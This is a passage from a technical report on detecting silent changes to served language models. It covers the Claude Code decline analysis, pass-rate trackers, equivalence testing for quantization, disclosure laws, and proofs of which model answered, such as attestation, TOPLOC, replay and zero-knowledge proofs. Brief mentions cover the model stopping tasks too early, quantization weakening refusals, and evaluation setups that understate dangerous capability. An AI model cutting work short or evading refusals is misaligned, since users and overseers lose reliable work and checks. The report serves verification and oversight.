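Willison (2026) wrote in a blog post that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", but that the models themselves were not to blame. Complaints continued after the fixes. InfoQ mentions a user who found the length limits still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. That user wrote a script that reminded Claude to check its work before each edit, and got better results. InfoQ takes this to confirm Anthropic's diagnosis, but such reminders might help with any system prompt. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* quotes a user who,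 on May 12, still considered Opus 4.7 weakened. The user may have found another fault or may have stopped trusting the model, so a company can't use complaints alone to confirm that a repair has worked.

### Stella Laurenzo's session logs

Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI infrastructure at a large chip maker, had measured the decline in Claude Code before Anthropic explained it. Her analysis covered 6,852 sessions from January to early April 2026, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Rentier Digital reports the main results:

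| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of reasoning | 2,200 characters (January) | 600 characters (March) |
| Files read before an edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Attempts to stop too early, as flagged by a script | 0 | About 10 a day (after March 8) |

Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, disputed part of this. Claude Code had begun to hide the model's reasoning from users, and saved sessions no longer contained its full text. Someone analyzing them could therefore mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He said that hiding the reasoning did not affect how much Claude thought.

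Cherny's objection applies to the reasoning length, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing, because the sessions still recorded each tool call. One would expect a model that puts in less effort to read fewer files.

The timing is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's explanation, because Laurenzo's analysis put the loss of reasoning at about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes in the postmortem. A fall of that size from 2,200 characters would leave about 730, so most of the decline to 600 had already happened. Cherny pointed to another change, Claude Code's switch on February 9 to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think. That switch, which Anthropic had tested and considered an improvement, could explain the earlier decline. Some users replied that Claude rushed to finish even at high effort, so the lower default could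 not explain their complaints.

The large sample does not establish the cause, because thousands of sessions from one group of users can share the same change in workload. Tasks may have become harder or more routine between January and March. Rerunning some January tasks on the January code would have shown whether this was the cause. Even so, the logs were much more useful to Anthropic than a general complaint, because they contained dates, counted actions and showed which behavior had changed.

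### Public trackers

Public trackers avoid the problem of changing workloads by giving a model the same kind of task every day. MarginLab runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. It uses the ordinary command-line program, so it can detect faults in Claude Code as well as in the model. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the change in pass rate that the tracker needs before it calls a result significant:

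| Tasks | Days at 50 a day | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | ±13.8 points |
| 350 | 7 | ±4.8 points |
| 1,400 | 28 | ±2.3 points |

The daily figure matches a simple calculation. If the true pass rate is 54%, the standard error for 50 tasks is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{50}} = 0.070,$$

and 1.96 times this is 13.8 points. Four days give 200 tasks and a threshold of about 6.9 points, so the tracker had little chance of detecting a 3-point drop from the length limit before Anthropic removed it. In January 2026, the Claude Code team confirmed another fault that had lasted only from January 26 to 28. A tracker that needs a month to detect a moderate drop will miss most faults this short.

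Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* describes a similar tracker. Its baseline for each model is the median pass rate over the first 14 days after release. Claude Code's baseline rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7, while three successive Codex models stayed between 54% and 58%. Brown then reports that Claude Code's pass rate fell to 52% over about seven days, and calls the drop significant at the 5% level.

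Brown gives no sample size. If the tracker also ran 50 tasks a day, a single day's score would need to fall about 13.2 points below a 65% baseline to be statistically significant, and the reported drop is 13. A full week at that level would be much stronger evidence, but Brown reports only the latest day's figure. The tracker draws 90% intervals, which should miss the true value on about one day in ten, or nine or ten times in 95 days, even if nothing changes. Brown also has a commercial interest, since he sells a service that lets customers switch between models.

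Even a convincing drop would not show what caused it. Brown suggests quantization, routing or load, but a Claude Code update could have the same effect, as the April 2026 faults showed.

### A procedure for isolating a cause

Someone with a complaint can often narrow down the cause without the provider's help. The cheapest steps come first:

1. **Save the evidence before changing anything.** Keep the exact request, the full conversation, the answer, the time, the app version, the settings and any request identifier. Switch on detailed logging and record the model name in each response. InfoQ reports complaints on Reddit that Claude Code hands work to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect, and that only its detailed logs show this.

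2. **Describe the symptom precisely.** "It switched to Korean" suggests a sampling fault, and "it forgets its plan after lunch" suggests a fault in how the app handles idle sessions. "It got dumber" fits almost any cause.

3. **Repeat the request in new sessions.** A fault that affects 16% of requests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 18 independent attempts, but a fault that affects 0.8% needs 373. Spread the attempts over several hours as well, because routing can be sticky.

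4. **Test an old task in its original state.** Take a task that the model used to complete, restore the code or documents as they were, and send the original prompt. Run it several times. If it still succeeds as often as before, the newer tasks are probably harder.

5. **Shorten the conversation.** Start again with only the information the task needs. If this restores the quality, look at the length of the input, compaction and the number of connected tools before suspecting the model.

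6. **Fix the settings.** Set the reasoning effort explicitly, since a default can change. If possible, run an older version of the app with the same model, which separates a change in the app from a change on the server.

7. **Compare the app with the API.** Send the same saved tasks both ways, with the same model name and effort, and compare each result with earlier results from the same route:

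| App | API | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | The app's system prompt, settings, context handling or routing |
| Worse | Worse | The model or the serving stack |
| Unchanged | Worse | The API's settings, or the servers behind it |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Harder tasks, longer conversations or chance |

8. **Compare platforms.** If the API is worse too, try the same model on another cloud service. In August 2025, the TPU faults affected Anthropic's own API but not Bedrock or Vertex AI. If the weights are public, compare the host with a reference copy.

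9. **Match the dates.** List every known change to the app, model, prompt and tools, and look for one that came just before the symptom. Allow for more than one cause, since faults that start on different days can look like a single gradual decline. A change can also be announced as routine, like the load balancing of August 29.

10. **Reverse one change at a time.** If the problem disappears, restore the change and see whether the problem comes back. Without that last check, a lucky run of good answers can look like a cure. Customers can do this with their own prompts, tools and app versions. For anything on the server, they have to send the provider the saved evidence, ideally with a short request that fails often.

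## Deciding when a serving change needs new safety tests or notice

A safety evaluation tests a model in one configuration: specific weights, number format, system prompt, reasoning effort and way of handling long conversations. The results may not hold if any of these changes. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that quantizing a model creates a different artifact "under the same nominal identity". But providers change their serving stacks too often to repeat every safety test after every change, so they need a way to decide which changes require new tests.

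### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn by playing. The organization behind it ran GPT-6 Astra in two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses an adapter for OpenAI's own API features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

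| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the standard setup and almost none with the adapter, so testing effort levels in only one setup would lead to the wrong conclusion about the other. Higher spending doesn't explain the adapter's advantage, since its 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

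OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect, which the company had found in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and the conversation's oldest messages once it passed 175,000 characters. With the settings OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A serving fault can remove the same information, as the Claude Code bug of March 2026 did by repeatedly deleting old reasoning.

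Astra's score on the standard setup is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, and its score with the adapter is useful for measuring what a customer can get by using OpenAI's features. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both on the standard setup.

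Setup errors are more dangerous in safety tests because they are easier to overlook. OpenAI investigated Sol's score because it seemed too low. On a test of hacking ability, a low score looks like good news, so a developer has less reason to check whether the setup lowered the score.

### Whether developers test what they serve

Some system cards make the tested configuration clear. The card for Claude Fable 5, for example, states whether each evaluation used the model with or without its safeguards. Astra's card is less informative about at least one test. TNW quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found "barely any details" about an internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items.

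TNW also reports that OpenAI revised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%, and that the higher figure came from a reasoning level OpenAI doesn't sell. Testing a dangerous capability at a higher reasoning level than the one on sale is the cautious choice, provided the developer discloses it. Developers also need to test refusals in the configuration customers use.

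The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires evaluations that both bring out a model's full capabilities and "match the expected use context". With some exceptions, outside evaluators must get access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

Outside evaluators can also test the wrong configuration. *HindsightBench* (2026) examines whether models use knowledge of later events in decisions set in the past. On one of its measures, the same Qwen3.6-27B weights showed an effect of 19.3 percentage points in FP8, 17.2 in 4-bit AWQ and 5.6 in bf16. If the runs were independent, the gap between FP8 and bf16 is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. *HindsightBench* concludes that audits must report the serving precision. If evaluators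 had tested the FP8 version, a later move to bf16 would have changed the measured effect more than a move to 4-bit AWQ, even though bf16 is more precise.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose a provider runs the same 1,000 questions before and after a change, and 53 answers go from right to wrong while 47 go from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 0.6 points. The difference is not significant in a paired test, but a test this small could easily miss a real loss of 2 points, so the result doesn't show that the two versions are equivalent.

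An equivalence test starts from a margin, the largest difference the provider is willing to accept. The provider then calculates a 90% interval for the true difference, and accepts the change only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. This keeps the risk of wrongly accepting a difference as large as the margin to 5%. The table shows what happens with a margin of 2 points if the same flip rates hold in larger tests:

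| Questions | Change in accuracy, 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.2 to +1.0 | No | Not established |
| 4,000 | −1.4 to +0.2 | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | −0.8 to −0.4 | Yes | Yes |

The largest test detects a real loss and shows that it is small enough to accept. If the rule for release were "no significant difference", a provider could make approval more likely by using fewer test questions.

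Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applies this reasoning to two 4-bit versions of Qwen2.5-7B, made with GPTQ and AWQ. On 1,000 mathematics questions, averaged over five calibration samples, their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but 17.66% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Singh calculates the number of questions needed as

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2},$$

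where p_d is the share of answers that flip and m is the margin. With a margin of 2 points, this gives 2,730 questions.

That number is right for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the new version is more than 2 points worse. With that many questions, the new version has an 80% chance of passing if the two versions are equally accurate. Singh uses the number for a two-sided test, which also fails if the new version might be more than 2 points better, and this lowers the chance of passing to 60%. Raising it back to 80% requires replacing 0.842 with 1.282, which increases the number of questions to about 3,780. For either test, halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

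Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or the individual answers readers would need to check it. The claims may still be true, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Similarly, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* warns that readers could easily mistake a single null result for proof that batching is safe.

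### A release procedure

**Compare the output distributions.** A provider has the weights, so it can run the old and new versions over the same saved answers and compare the probabilities they give to each next token x:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|p_{\text{new}}(x) - p_{\text{old}}(x)\right|.$$

In the earlier " Paris" example, d is 0.018. If the old version wrote the answers, the sum of the average d at each position is an upper limit on how much the probability of any outcome, such as a refusal, can differ between versions. If d averages 0.0001 over 100 tokens, the refusal rate on those prompts can change by at most 1 percentage point. If it averages 0.018, the limit is 180 points, which is uninformative because a rate can't change by more than 100.

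The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts in the test, so the test needs to include harmful requests, jailbreaks and long conversations. Running saved answers through a model doesn't test the sampler or the code that generates one token at a time, so the provider still has to generate some new answers. Without them, the test would have missed Anthropic's top-k fault.

**Tasks and safety need separate tests.** If the first comparison can't rule out a meaningful shift, the provider needs to test each directly, with a sample large enough to detect the smallest loss that matters. For example, if a fall of 1 percentage point in the refusal rate matters and about 2% of responses flip between refusing and complying, the one-sided version of Singh's formula gives a sample size of about 1,240 harmful requests. Good quality scores can't replace this safety test, because quantization and cache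 compression can weaken refusals while leaving quality almost unchanged.

A quick screen can help a provider decide which versions to test first. Kadadekar built one that measures changes in how refusals are worded, including their opening words and length. Among 45 versions, it rated 23 as low risk and flagged all ten quantized versions that refused much less often but lost little or no quality. Kadadekar chose the threshold using the same 45 versions, so a provider would have to recalibrate the screen for its own models.

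The scoring rules also have to stay fixed. Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's existing outputs, and its measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

**The provider should try the change on a small share of traffic.** It assigns a random 1% of conversations to the new version and compares them with other conversations from the same hours, so harder tasks or a busy afternoon affect both groups equally. The trial has to include every type of chip and partner cloud, as well as sessions that resume after a break.

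The trial should run long enough to detect rare faults. If n independent requests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 requests without a failure. A service that handles ten million requests a day would reach that number in about seven hours with 1% of its traffic in the trial, though a full day would also cover quiet and busy periods. Each response in the trial should include a code that identifies the new configuration, or a customer's benchmark could mix two versions without anyone knowing.

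**Continued testing and rollback.** Small trials can miss faults that appear only at full load or after a later router change, so the same tests need to continue on the production servers. The provider should decide in advance which results would trigger a rollback, before anyone has a launch to defend. It should also save the weights, engine and settings together as one version, because reverting only one component can create an untested combination. When Anthropic removed a workaround in August 2025, for example, it exposed another bug.

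### What current laws require

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers can choose to follow its code of practice to demonstrate compliance, though doing so is not conclusive proof. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reports that the EU's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

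The code requires a provider to update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". According to Samwald and colleagues, one such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. Their examples are further post-training, new tools and an "increase in inference compute". If a deliberate change triggers the update, the provider must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the trigger as a "significant update" of an existing model.

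Quantization is not among the examples, so it would count only if it materially changed the model's behavior or otherwise undermined the safety case. A higher default reasoning effort fits "increase in inference compute" much more closely. Routing requests to a weaker model would usually not increase systemic risk, but routing them around a safeguard could. Another ground is a development that undermines the "external validity" of the evaluations, meaning how well they predict behavior outside the test. A provider that tested a model in 16 bits and now serves it in 4 could meet this condition if it has no evidence that the two versions behave alike.

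For smaller changes, the code requires "lighter-touch" tests at trigger points that the provider defines, which could include a switch to a new number format. The provider sends the full report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk. A provider could therefore follow the code without telling its customers that the cache format had changed.

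California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments in the report.

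SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts, so a company could include quantization or leave it out. Anthropic has supported a similar standard for updating system cards. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knowingly used results from a safer configuration to describe a riskier one could violate that ban even if its framework never mentions quantization.

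New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York and California as requiring identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's maximum penalty is higher for repeat violations, at $3 million instead of $1 million. New York's new oversight office can also add reporting requirements, so it could address serving changes later.

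On a plain reading, the rules apply to common changes as follows:

| Change | EU code: full risk assessment | California and New York: new transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | If behavior changes materially | Likely, if the retraining is substantial |
| Quantized weights or cache | If behavior changes materially or the safety case no longer holds | Depends on the developer's criteria |
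| Higher default reasoning effort | Likely, if the increase is material | Depends on the developer's criteria |
| Routing to an older, weaker model | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Routing around a safeguard | If it undermines the safety case | Depends on the developer's criteria |

The state laws also don't cover most hosts of open-weight models, because a "frontier developer" is someone who trained the model or began to train it. A company that only downloads and quantizes a model doesn't qualify. Yet nearly all the changes that Chauvin and colleagues suspected were in open-weight models.

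### Four levels of response

Notice and safety testing answer different needs. A new writing style can break a customer's application without creating any danger, while a faulty safeguard can be dangerous without affecting most customers. A provider could combine the legal triggers with its test margins like this:

| Response | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No public notice | Tests establish that any shift is negligible | A router change among equivalent servers |
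| Changelog entry | Outputs shift measurably, but tasks and safety stay within their margins | A well-calibrated FP8 cache |
| New version name | The weights change, or a task result may fall outside its margin | Retraining; a lower default reasoning effort |
| New safety tests before release | The change could affect safeguards or dangerous capabilities, and existing tests don't cover it | A 4-bit cache; a new system prompt; a higher reasoning effort |

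A provider can combine the last response with any of the others. After introducing a new version name, the provider should keep the old one working long enough for customers to compare the two. Under this scheme, a provider that hasn't run a large enough test can't choose the lowest level, so the burden of uncertainty falls on the company that can reduce it.

### Objections to more notice

Providers could reasonably worry that customers will ignore notices if they receive too many. Notices of large shifts would probably be manageable, since Chauvin and colleagues suspected fewer than one such shift a year per endpoint on average. Providers could report smaller shifts through a configuration code in each response and reserve emails for changes that require customers to act.

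Trade secrets justify withholding the details of a change more than they justify withholding notice of it. Disclosing a cache format may reveal something about a host's costs, but customers mainly need to know when the change happened and what effects were measured. Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that developers must keep the full text for five years and describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for redacting allows. The same rule could apply to changelogs.

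Testing can also delay urgent repairs. The EU code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for evaluating most systemic risks, which is too long to wait for a fix when a model is inserting Thai characters into English answers. A provider can avoid most of the delay by returning to a fully tested configuration. A new fix that restores the tested behavior probably wouldn't trigger a full assessment either, because it doesn't weaken the original safety case. But the code makes no explicit exception for emergencies, so the provider would need quick tests ready to show that the fix works.

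Attackers could benefit from learning that a provider has loosened a filter or adopted a cache format that weakens refusals. Hiding the date of a change gives limited protection if the endpoint returns log probabilities, because anyone can track those for a few cents a month. The details of the change are more sensitive, but a provider can withhold them and still announce that something changed. If a change weakens refusals so much that even announcing it would be dangerous, the provider has a good reason not to deploy the change.

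## Proving which model produced an output

Statistical tests can indicate whether a substitution is likely, but they can't show which model wrote a particular answer. Evaluators also can't confirm that a provider is serving the model they tested (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). A provider could offer proof of which model it used by using special hardware or cryptography, or by letting a verifier repeat some of the work.

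### What a proof has to cover

A complete proof ties together the weights, the code that runs them, the settings, the request and the answer. A provider can change anything the proof leaves out and still pass. For example, Claude Fable 5's original hidden safeguard could edit the prompt or add steering vectors. The weakened answers would still have passed a proof that covered only the weights. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* treats the incident as evidence that other invisible interventions are feasible, even if the developer's training goals stay the same.

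Most proofs rely on hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes that the machine that runs the model sign one hash of everything together:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\big(h(\pi,\ \sigma_{\text{in}},\ \sigma_{M},\ y)\big),$$

where π is the system prompt, σ_in is a signed hash of the inputs, σ_M is a signed statement about the model, and y is the answer. If anyone later edits the prompt or the answer, the signature no longer matches. The customer can also include a fresh random number in each request. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, uses such numbers to stop a provider from reusing an old answer along with its old proof.

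It also matters who signs. *AEX* (2026) describes signed receipts that link a request to its complete answer, even when the request passes through several companies. But a receipt shows only who vouched for the answer, and Song objects that it is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Receipts are still useful in a dispute because a customer who proves a substitution can show that the provider signed a false statement.

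### Hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs inside it. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software and data it has loaded. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model endpoint this way:

1. The processor starts a virtual machine in protected memory and hashes its core software as it loads. These hashes are called the measurement.
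2. A small start-up program, which the measurement covers, checks the disk that holds the inference software.
3. The processor opens a secure channel to a GPU that has its own protected memory.
4. The inference program hashes the model's weights and compares the result with the expected value.
5. The program creates a pair of encryption keys, and the hardware signs a report that ties the public key to the measurement.
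6. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with a published value. If both are right, it encrypts the request so that only that machine can read it.

The protection slows a busy server only slightly. When Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B from one H100 GPU, it reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15.4% with one request at a time. The slowdown could be different for a large model spread over many GPUs.

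### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, uses attestation. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution at the factory before sealing the server. Several Apple teams check it again at the data center while an outside observer monitors the process. The server then gets a certificate for keys held in its Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. The server can run only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and nobody can add code while it is running.

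Apple publishes the measurements of this code in an append-only log, so it can't remove an entry without detection. When a phone needs a larger model, a load balancer suggests several servers, and the phone accepts only those whose measurements match the log. It encrypts the prompt, the choice of model and the settings for those servers alone, so neither the load balancer nor an unlisted machine that receives the request can read it.

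Apple designed the system for privacy, and it is less complete as proof of which model answered. Model files get the same integrity protection as the operating system, but Apple's promise to log measurements refers to code. If the log also covers model files, switching to a quantized model would create a new entry, but the entry alone wouldn't show what had changed. Apple may take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software for inspection. In 2024, Trail of Bits' *PCC* also warned that attestation gives users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the signing keys.

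In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. For components that could leak user data, attestation there depends on at least two independent vendors, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the hardware. Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and it planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

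A small company can set stricter rules. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journaling app that sends work to a model on Microsoft's cloud. The app checks signed evidence from the AMD processor, the virtual machine and the Nvidia GPU before it sends anything. The values it accepts are in its open-source code, so the company can't change them without releasing a new version. This suits a service with one small model, but a host that updates its engine every week would also have to keep updating its customers' software.

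### What large laboratories offer in late 2026

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI introduced private inference, which uses attested hardware, on September 29, 2026, and announced on November 25 that a small group of business customers was testing it. The feature is meant to keep OpenAI from reading their data. A customer who also wants proof of which model is running would need to ask whether the attestation covers the weights.

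Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Anthropic has published a white paper on similar technology. But *Beyond Training*, a survey from September 2026, found no documented confidential inference at Anthropic or OpenAI, and none available through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock APIs. So ordinary API customers of these companies still can't use attestation to check which weights produced an answer.

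Google uses TEEs in Private AI Compute and publishes hashes of its software, though eWEEK's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* notes that Google controls the infrastructure. Cohere has added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for businesses that want dedicated servers. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the company plans to make the whole serving stack open source so that auditors can check it for leaks.

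### What attestation leaves open

A valid attestation can cover less than a customer assumes. If the measured program loads whatever weights are in a certain folder, someone can replace the weights without changing the program's measurement. The program therefore has to hash the weights and include the hash in the signed report. The report also has to cover start-up options, which can quantize the weights or compress the cache without changing any file.

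A router outside the protected machine can send a request elsewhere. Apple avoids this by having the phone itself check the servers and encrypt the request for them. If a gateway does the checking for the customer, it could check one machine and get the answer from another. A router inside the protected machine might run code that openly allows fallback to a weaker model, and the attestation would then be valid whichever model answered.

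A matching hash doesn't show that the model works well. The broken models in Ollama's library would have passed a hash check, and so would a model its provider had quantized before launch.

Cai and colleagues conclude that the inference program has to be open source, although the weights can stay private. If the code is secret, a customer can confirm that the program's measurement matches a published number without knowing what the program does. A provider that won't publish its code needs a reviewer whom customers trust to read the code, build the program and confirm that it produces the published measurement.

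Attestation also shifts trust from the provider to the chip maker, whose keys and hardware have to be secure. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and these matter more for proving a model's identity than for many other uses because the provider under suspicion usually has access to the machines. Song adds that attestation on confidential-computing GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so it would cover only part of Anthropic's service.

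### TOPLOC's activation fingerprints

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, lets a host attach compact evidence of the model's internal calculations to each answer. For every 32 tokens, the host picks the largest activations in the model's last hidden layer, since rounding changes large values relatively little. It then stores a polynomial whose curve passes through those values at their positions.

With only two activations, the curve is a straight line. If the largest values are 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3, the host sends the line 2x + 3. A verifier with the same model runs the finished text through it and finds its own largest activations. If these are also 5 at position 1 and 9 at position 3, they match the line. If a different model has its largest activation at position 4, with a value of 6, the line gives 11 there and the check fails. TOPLOC uses many more values, modular arithmetic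 and a tolerance for rounding.

TOPLOC's evidence takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kB for a 1,000-token answer. Storing all the activations for 32 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 262 kB. In tests, the method could distinguish between models, prompts and levels of precision, but TOPLOC leaves FP8 arithmetic and cache compression for future work.

In November 2026, Song still listed TOPLOC among the methods that require the verifier to have the weights and the full text. TOPLOC is therefore much better suited to checking hosts of open-weight models than closed APIs. The verifier also has to know the agreed system prompt, because if it gets the prompt from the host, it can't detect whether the host changed it.

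### Replaying a sample of requests

A verifier can also rerun a random sample of past requests and compare the results with the host's answers. Token-DiFR does this with a shared random seed. It needs only a fast prefill pass, so replaying 1% of a host's traffic would take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing needed to generate all the answers.

Random selection makes occasional cheating risky. If a host diverts a share s of requests to another model, and the verifier recognizes every diverted answer it replays, the chance of missing the fraud in n replays is

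$$(1-s)^n.$$

With s = 5%, the chance drops below 5% once n reaches 59, no matter how many requests the host serves. The verifier needs more text to detect smaller changes, such as an FP8 cache, and could collect it over several replays.

The host has to commit to its records before it learns which requests the verifier will choose. Otherwise it could run the right model afterward and falsify those records. CommitLLM is a protocol for open-weight models, developed by researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass. The host makes these commitments while it serves requests as usual, and a verifier can audit them later.

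Replay normally requires a tolerance for rounding differences. With batch-invariant kernels and identical hardware, the verifier could require an exact match instead. For a closed model, the main obstacle is access to the weights, so the verifier would probably have to work on the developer's premises. The verifier would also need to see customers' prompts, which may be confidential.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

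A zero-knowledge proof can show that a provider did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights but keeps them secret. It then proves that each answer comes from the committed weights. Anyone can check these proofs without trusting the provider or the chip maker.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the calculation. To check a claimed matrix product AB = C, for example, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

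$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

For square matrices with 4,096 rows, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to compute AB in the ordinary way. If the entries are whole numbers modulo a prime p and at least one entry of C is wrong, the test passes with probability at most 1/p. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models, uses a 31-bit number system, for which 1/p is about one in two billion. Real proofs use more elaborate versions of this check and add cryptography to hide the weights.

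The test needs exact arithmetic because ordinary floating-point rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even if the provider is honest. Most proof systems therefore use a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers.

Proofs have become much faster since 2024. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system from that year, took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. They also quote an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for every token, but one proof can cover a whole text.

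FlashProve, which Anthropic released with outside researchers in November 2026, does this for a far larger model. Pogorelec reports that it proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Proving a 1,024-token request would therefore take about nine seconds. The proof is about 18.8 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

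Proving still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model in vLLM, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Song's comparison is with prefill, the faster phase of serving. Proving a random 1% of responses would still add about 70% to the GPU time a provider uses for prefill. Anthropic also warns that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

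FlashProve's whole-number model also differs noticeably from the original. *Sable* reports that the whole-number model's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Some of the difference may come from the 4-bit weights that FlashProve used. If tokens differed independently at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers would match the original model's at temperature 0. A provider would have to serve the whole-number model, because it couldn't prove most of the original model's answers.

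Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid this by checking the floating-point calculations that the server performed. It tests a random sample of them and allows each a small rounding error. If half of the computation is wrong, one random check misses the problem half the time, but the probability that 105 checks all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Using this many checks protects against a provider that keeps generating proofs until one passes.

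By default, however, FlashProve-Next guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Even at the default threshold, one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, so the system is far from ready for a large commercial service.

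Lighter methods give up some certainty for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes committing to a model's activations and revealing a few random paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the method assumes that a different model would produce recognizably different activations, so it provides less certainty than a mathematical proof that the calculation was correct.

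### Which changes each method would catch

| Method | Lower precision | Compressed cache | Swapped model | Changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
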